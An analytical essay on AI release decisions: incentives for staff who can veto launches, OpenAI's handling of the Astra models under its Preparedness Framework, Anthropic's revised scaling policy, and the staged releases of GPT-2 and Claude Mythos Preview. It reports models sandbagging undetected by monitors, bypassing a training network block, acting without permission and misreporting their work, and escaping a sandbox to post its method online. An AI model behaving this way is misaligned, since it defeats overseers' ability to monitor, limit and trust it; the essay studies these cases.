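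The ethics staff in the earlier interviews seldom had such power. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in 2023. "We're not in the business of saying 'stop,'" one of them said, explaining that the team tried to guide work rather than block it. The interviewee admitted that this ruled out radical changes but thought that other teams would otherwise ignore the advice.

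Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews proposed something much stronger. They wanted many people to have a veto, from individual employees to outside investors, and nobody to be able to overrule a decision to stop. Like giving every lab a veto, this would let the most pessimistic person decide.

People with the power to block a release may also need protection from the teams whose products they block. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he would have had to tell teams to cancel products just before launch. He had no protection if they took it badly. A company that wants someone to do this job has to ensure that the product team doesn't write that person's review or control the budget for the next hire.

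### Why shares pull both ways

Shares make up most of Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's pay and a large part of what AI companies offer staff. They give employees reason both to release a profitable model and to fear a disaster.

Suppose an employee holds $2 million in shares. A release is likely to raise their value by 5%, or $100,000, but there is a 2% chance of a disaster that would halve it. The risk costs her $20,000 on average, so she gains $80,000 from the release. The chance of disaster would have to exceed 10% before she had a financial reason to hold the model back.

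Shares encourage employees to think further ahead than annual bonuses do. An employee who cannot sell for four years has a reason to care about a scandal in year three. A public listing weakens this effect because staff can eventually sell whenever they like. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026.

Paying staff in shares brings their interests closer to the company's, but does little to bring the company's interests closer to everyone else's. Employees who hold shares lose money only when harm lowers the share price, so they lose nothing if outsiders suffer and the company doesn't have to pay. Shares also cannot fall below zero, so if a $1 trillion disaster would wipe out an employee's holding, the employee has no further financial reason to avoid a $5 trillion one.

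Pay terms can also discourage people from speaking up. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. An employee who expects to lose a few million dollars for describing a safety problem in public will probably be more inclined to doubt that the problem is real.

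### Keeping the people who want restraint

A company can gain from holding back if its staff would otherwise leave. When OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that without the pause even more of its researchers would have left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported his argument along with a list of recent departures:

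- Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year
- Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems
- Joshua Achiam, chief futurist and former head of mission alignment
- Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams

Axios gave no reasons for these departures. All four people left before the pause, so it could not have kept them. Freedman's claim is about people who stayed. He offered no figures, but the claim is plausible because many employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in favour of pacing that July.

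If a pause keeps even a few researchers of Noam Shazeer's standing from leaving, the savings might cover its cost, given what Google reportedly paid in the deal that brought him back.

The wish to keep staff can also push a company to release a system. Shazeer had left Google after it refused to release his chatbot. Researchers want people to use what they build, and some will move to a company that will release it. Whether restraint helps a company keep its staff therefore depends on whom it has hired. If the cautious people leave first, those who remain will be keener to release, and holding back the next system will do less for morale. A company that starts holding back systems only after its safety leaders have left will probably gain little in morale or retention.

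### How to reward good judgement

If a company paid a bonus for every veto, the people who decide on releases would veto a great many of them. The product manager who complained to Smith and colleagues about promotions also warned that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to proceed would be "a disaster for the company".

Penalising every needless veto would also be a mistake. Suppose a reviewer examines 200 products, of which 10 are harmful. She stops 8 of the harmful ones and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so about 70% of her vetoes are needless. But if each harmful release would have caused 1,000 units of harm to society and each needless veto loses 100 units of benefit, she has prevented 8,000 units of harm and lost 1,900 units of benefit. A company that judged her by the share of her vetoes that were needless would push her to approve products that she ought to stop.

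One alternative is to reward accurate forecasts. The reviewer would state the chance that each product will cause a specified harm within, say, a year of release, and the company would later check whether it did. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the harm happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. A reviewer who believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 if she says 10%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.10 if she says zero. She does best by giving her honest estimate, whether or not the product ships.

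When a reviewer vetoes a product, the company often cannot find out whether her forecast was right, though it might learn something if it later released the product to a few users or if a rival released a substitute. A reviewer with a poor record could therefore protect her score by blocking everything. To avoid this, the company could have someone else make the final decision, or score her on forecasts that it can check before release, such as how many serious flaws outside testers will find.

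Forecast scores are least useful for the harms that matter most, because twenty releases are too few to tell a good forecaster of one-in-a-thousand catastrophes from a bad one. For these harms, someone has to judge the reasoning, much as Microsoft's compensation committee judges security work with an outsider's advice. When she makes her decision, the reviewer could write down what harm she expects, how likely she thinks it is and what change would make the product safe to release. An outside panel could assess those reasons a year later, without treating the absence of a disaster as proof that she was wrong. Her pay would depend on the quality of her reasons, not on whether she approved the release.

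## Company rules that can stop or delay a release

A reviewer has a stronger case for stopping a launch if the company has already announced which test results would stop it. Anthropic published such rules in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. These safety frameworks specify which safeguards a model's abilities require before the company may continue developing or release it. A level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter requirements is called a capability threshold.

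In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a model named Astra might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's rules called for a halt to development at that threshold, but Astra was on sale four weeks later.

### From a test result to a hold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that did $250 million of damage to outsiders would cause only about a thousandth of the damage needed to meet that definition. For harm this severe, OpenAI tracks three areas, each with two thresholds.

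| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
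| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it wrote that it would halt further development of any such model until it had.

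OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. The group considers how reliable the tests are as well as the scores.

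For a model over a threshold, staff then list the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each and the evidence that it works. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

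A hold therefore needs either the chief executive's agreement or directors willing to overrule him. The procedure still makes bad news harder to ignore, because OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

### How Astra went from a pause to a release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, but let the rest continue.

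OpenAI already had another reason to slow down, because it had begun tightening security throughout its research after the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it stopped training its latest models for two weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. These delays can't all be attributed to the framework, since the break-in might have caused most of them anyway. OpenAI does say that the 7 August finding led to one new requirement, that staff monitor Astra whenever it used tools.

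OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a web page let an attacker run commands on the computer. It had also given an ordinary user's account full control of an operating system.

With its new safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only defence and each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 36% chance of getting at least one request through. OpenAI also used separate software to detect misuse and initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work, as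 Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, included a result that was a reason to delay the release. Astra had more control than its predecessor over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

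The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Both results could be right, because a model can respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another.

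It is hard to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In 2025 it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision. It wrote the new security requirements while some work on Astra continued, then decided that Astra met them. Outsiders therefore had no standard published in advance to check that decision against, though engineers could hardly have written detailed requirements for a model they had never seen.

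### Why OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in describing what it had done.

The model had improved in one respect, since it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that avoiding this "laziness" trades off against staying within scope. A model that learns to push past obstacles may also push past restrictions.

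OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra's successor because it behaved worse than Astra, not because it crossed a capability threshold. Astra was already on sale with a Critical rating. Jain called the company's standard for release "extremely high" but gave no figure. The Critical rating still matters indirectly, because a model that ignores limits is more dangerous if it is also highly skilled at hacking.

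The decision didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. The conference was the day after the announcement about Astra.

In a separate case on 20 September, a different model got around a network block during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that an alarm went off after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff were supposed to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

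### What the holds cost

| What OpenAI held back | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July break-in | 2 weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | More than 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September | 27 days |
| Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later |

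OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the announcement, but the delay may have been longer or shorter because OpenAI had not named a release date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and an October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra would have come 17 to 47 days earlier.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, a company that spends $100 million on computing to run such models would spend another $20 million on monitoring, and that spending would continue after the hold ended.

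The lost sales are harder to estimate, since customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper and scored higher on a general index. On that index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at its launch, against 65 for Fable 5.2, 60 for Carbon and about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore had a weaker flagship than two rivals for part of the autumn. Nobody outside the company knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have closed the gap, or how many customers left because of it.

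### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

OpenAI slowed down in August while its rivals carried on. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do the same if necessary, but withdrew the promise six months before OpenAI's pause.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), the company replaced it with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and left the decision to continue to its own discretion.

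Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. According to the new policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the result could be "a world that is less safe" if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

That can be true, but it depends on how likely the pause is to put a careless rival ahead. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if a careless rival leads, 6% if a careful company leads with unfinished safeguards, and 2% if the careful company finishes its safeguards and still leads. Pausing is then safer if the chance that it puts the rival ahead is below 50%. That would probably be true of a two-week pause but not a two-year one. Anthropic's argument therefore supports limiting how long it would pause alone better than it supports making no commitment at all.

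Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and critics had a simpler complaint, that Anthropic had broken its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders saw it that way and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. This does damage beyond Anthropic, because companies that trust their rivals less are less likely to hold back.

Anthropic (2026) defended the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. The policy provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. An honest statement that the company won't pause alone is also better than a promise it would break in a crisis. Anthropic still showed restraint only weeks later, when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

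### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception for competition. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

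The company's reasoning is that its safeguards protect people less when a dangerous substitute is already available. The last condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom. It would work between two companies with the same clause, because neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. It works less well if a third company is careless. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and two companies scored 90 and 80 while a third released a similar model at 20, the first two could both drop to just above 20.

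The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, but "meaningfully" leaves room for argument. For example, a rival's model might raise the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 3%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI might add another 0.2 percentage points. If the attack would do $200 billion of damage, that addition would cost society an average of $400 million a year, even though it is small compared with 3%.

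OpenAI didn't invoke the exception in its August and September announcements about Astra. But the Safety Advisory Group may take rivals' models into account even without the exception, because the existing risk from other companies' releases is one factor it considers when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

A company that finds a rule inconvenient can also change it openly. OpenAI decides on changes to its framework the same way it decides on releases. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive makes the decision. The chief executive, whom the rules are meant to restrain, can therefore rewrite them unless the board objects.

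In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that OpenAI would handle this risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI had decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. That may be right, but a model's skill at persuasion can no longer delay or stop a release under the framework.

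Anthropic has changed its rules more often. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years.

Both companies defend revisions as a way of learning. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and says it has learned from its own testing and from outside experts which risks matter most. A rule from 2023 that nobody could change would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. But a company learns which rules are useless at about the same time as it learns which ones cost it money, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two led to a change. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to justify material changes, but lets them decide most of the content.

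A threshold can also become less useful without any change in wording. By November, both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper, everyday GPT-6.2 Sol had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Three months earlier, the mere possibility of that rating had been enough to pause work. OpenAI would answer that it now has safeguards for such models, which is how a framework should work. But once every new model is over the highest threshold, staff can no longer use the rating to decide which of them to worry about.

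Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told KBC that independent, government-approved regulators should also check safety. The judgement would still be difficult, but a regulator would not lose sales by blocking a release.

### Whether directors may lawfully give up profit

In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the law gives even an ordinary company's directors a lot of freedom, though executives sometimes suggest that it obliges them to make as much money as possible. Courts seldom overturn a decision that directors can connect with the company's long-term interests, and fear of lawsuits or a ruined reputation would usually be enough to justify delaying a dangerous model.

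Directors lose this freedom when they openly put others ahead of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had defended as protecting the website's public-service culture. The judge held that the directors of a for-profit company couldn't adopt a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. In the first section's example, release brought the developer 50 and cost society 90, after allowing for everything the developer would have to pay. An ordinary company's directors would have a weak legal defence if they gave up that 50 purely to benefit outsiders.

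Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. If directors are well informed and have no personal conflict of interest, the law protects almost any balance that a sensible person could approve.

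This allows directors to hold back a model but doesn't require them to. Directors who release the model can also claim to have balanced everyone's interests, and the people harmed can't sue them for getting the balance wrong. Only shareholders can sue, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders are more likely to sue over lost profit than over harm to other people.

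### Who controls the directors

Anthropic's founders have made sure such shareholders can't outvote them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the seven co-founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the votes. The share keeps that power until about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with expertise in AI safety and public policy, holds another special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. thezvi points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support, which makes it a weaker check on them than it appears. Employees vote on such matters through their own shares, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

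Public investors therefore can't replace the board if it holds back a profitable model. They can still sell their shares, and Anthropic still has to pay its computing bills. The same arrangement protects the founders if they decide to release a model that the Trust considers dangerous. The outcome would then depend on the employees, whose shares might gain value from the release.

OpenAI relies more on its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that go beyond what the law requires of public benefit corporations. On safety and security questions, the operating company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee can also stop a release even if the framework would allow it.

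On paper, the committee's power to block a release is the strongest at either company. OpenAI didn't mention the committee in its August and September announcements about Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether its members challenged anything or only received the reports. The members also depend on the company's staff for test results, and if they hear about a problem late, they have little time to act on it.

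### Models that stay inside the company

If directors block a release, the company may still use the model internally. OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe whether it used them internally or released them, but used the phrase "extremely high bar" only for those it ships to users.

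A lower standard for internal use makes some sense, because a company has far fewer employees than customers, knows who they are, and can switch the model off. But an internal model may have access to the company's code and computing clusters, and researchers often test it before finishing its safeguards. ITPro noted that most of the recent incidents with uncontrolled agents happened during companies' internal tests rather than customers' use.

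OpenAI's framework already covered some internal use before those incidents, and the company has gone further since July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three stages, in which a model first runs in isolated research systems, then helps employees with practical work and finally reaches the public. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI also now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access.

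OpenAI's rules are weakest for models that help to build other models. A High rating for self-improvement requires strong security against theft and attack, but it doesn't limit what employees may do with the model. InfoCity reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with that rating. OpenAI must halt development at the Critical threshold, which can be met in either of two ways. The first is for the model to be a superhuman research scientist, which is hard to measure. The second is for AI to progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, so that a generation's worth of improvement takes about four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three more generations by the time this second test was met.

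A company also gives up much less by withholding a model than by stopping work, because it loses the sales but can still use the model internally, which can speed up its research. A company under pressure to show restraint will therefore usually prefer to withhold. The public gets less protection than the announcement suggests, and none of the benefits of using the model.

Some of the people closest to these models doubt that either course is safe. According to Daily Sabah, those who spoke to Axios about Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 worried mainly about two things. They said reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for its rewards and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. One researcher feared that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully",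 according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

These sources were anonymous and made up a tiny share of the staff at two companies, one of which, Anthropic, employed about 5,300 people. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But there is good reason to take the second worry seriously, because OpenAI itself had reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors, at least when testers told it to. The unreleased models are also very capable. Daily Sabah reported that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

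The insiders disagreed about what to do. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one option under discussion, which was for companies to offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical products. That would reduce misuse by the public but do little about a model that deceives the staff testing it. Stopping training, as some employees wanted, would address that danger more directly. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but neither company promised to stop training.

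## Releasing to selected users first

Limited release lets a developer earn money or goodwill from a model it doesn't yet trust the public with, while it builds safeguards. It can bring in more money than general release, as in the earlier example of a model sold only to a few large firms. The best-documented cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

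On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company therefore released only a small version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

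Larger versions followed over nine months. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with more parameters generally wrote better.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, for research only. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI staff meanwhile monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the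 announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn interest in misusing the model. They also admitted that they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, according to OpenAI. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the next largest, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

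No good defence had emerged after nine months. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it had written in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a machine wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a forum, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both machine and human posts. It would catch 950 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 4,950 written by people.

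OpenAI reported that by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published theirs, described in *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released the full model, which ended the delay for anyone who knew where to find it.

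### Why critics called it publicity

Many academics who worked on language models thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton tweeted that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was "how *unremarkable* the technology is", IEEE Spectrum reported. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, so a wave of stories about a dangerous AI appeared on the same day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

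Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release for its model Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so any reward came as attention, recruits and perhaps investors. The February announcement mentioned that the company was hiring. OpenAI published evidence that weakened its own warning and then released the full model for free, which counts against the charge of pure hype. The fear of mass disinformation turned out to be exaggerated, at least for GPT-2. That doesn't make the delay dishonest, but it did make later warnings less credible.

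Howard thought the academics were missing the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by GPT-2. He estimated that an outsider could train a similar model for between $50,000 and $100,000. He worried that a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, while small organisations trying to detect or resist the campaign often could not and would have to wait for access.

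### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Seven years later Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

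The search that uncovered the OpenBSD flaw was also cheap. Its 1,000 attempts cost about $20,000 in computing, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. In a test on one part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous best model. The test left out Firefox's other layers of defence, and most of the successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers have since fixed.

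Anthropic also worried about accidents. When researchers asked an early version to try to escape from a closed test environment and message one of them, it got onto the internet and emailed him. It also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. A customer that gave such a model access to company systems might suffer damage even if nobody attacked it.

### From 50 organisations to a public version

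Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared the model, started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50, though some reports counted only 40. The terms allowed participants to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

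By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, from more than 15 countries, many of them working in healthcare, water and power. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

A week later Anthropic put a public version, Claude Fable 5, on sale and described its safeguards as robust enough for general release. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check each request. If a request concerns hacking, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a general way round the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards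 one in a brief test.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, since Anthropic must have nearly finished the classifiers when it wrote the first. This may be partly because the company wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's are strong but imprecise, and Anthropic admitted that they sometimes block harmless requests. Still, anyone who relied on the 2 June statement to make plans would have expected a much longer wait.

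Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after the April announcement. It then went offline for about two weeks because of US export controls, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The hacking ability stayed restricted. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

### What Anthropic gained

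Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million that it produced. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, cost a fifth as much. A security scan that used 10 million tokens of input and 2 million of output would cost $500 instead of $100. Mythos was also more expensive to run, so not all of the difference was profit.

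The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value of $100 million. At the company's usual margin of about 85%, the computing would cost about $15 million. If computing capacity was short and Anthropic had to turn away paying customers to serve the partners, the true cost could approach the full $100 million. Even that was little more than one day's revenue at Anthropic's April rate.

For that money the company got many of the world's largest technology firms to build its model into their security work. Several of them, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) quotes Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, who said the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". These officers often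 help decide which software a large company may buy, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. His view is plausible, but nobody has measured how many contracts the project won.

Anthropic's sales figures don't show whether holding back Mythos Preview helped or hurt its revenue. Revenue was running at $30 billion a year by early April, which implied a 58% surge in March alone. But Anthropic announced that figure the day before it announced Mythos Preview, so holding the model back can't explain the surge. News of the model had leaked in March, but customers could only buy the existing Claude models. Revenue then grew 145% in the second quarter, although Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for most of it. The restriction didn't cripple the business, but an earlier general release might have brought in even more if Anthropic had had enough computers to serve the model.

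### Shortage, publicity or caution

Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse, but thought the company probably didn't have enough computing power to offer Mythos widely. The leaked draft and the usage caps mentioned earlier are evidence for this, and so is the demand for Claude, which had more than doubled in under two months. When Fable 5 came out in June at less than half of Mythos Preview's price, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then bring it back when capacity allowed.

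A shortage of computing explains high prices and usage limits better than it explains a rule that customers may use the model only for cybersecurity. It also can't explain why, in June, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody but kept Mythos 5 for approved defenders. The two are the same model at the same price, so they should cost about the same to run. Most likely, the shortage contributed to the delay between April and June, and Anthropic limited who could use the model for hacking because it feared misuse.

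Understanding AI suggests another motive. Competitors learn from every model a company releases, so a company with a lead has a reason to keep its best model away from them. Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners, which weakens the point, but the terms allowed them to use Mythos only for security. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for customers who collect its answers to train a competing model.

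In 2026, Gary Marcus and others revived the charge that the whole thing was marketing. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described months of headlines that "teased" the model. The charge is hard to refute because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful. Holding the model back is weak evidence against it, since a company with a mediocre model would give up few sales by doing the same.

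Evidence is stronger when outsiders can check it. Anthropic described flaws that the software's maintainers had confirmed and fixed. For many of the other flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that anyone could later verify that it had known the details in April. OpenAI had nothing comparable in 2019. Anthropic's warning could be true even though the company surely benefited from the publicity.

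### Who waits the longest

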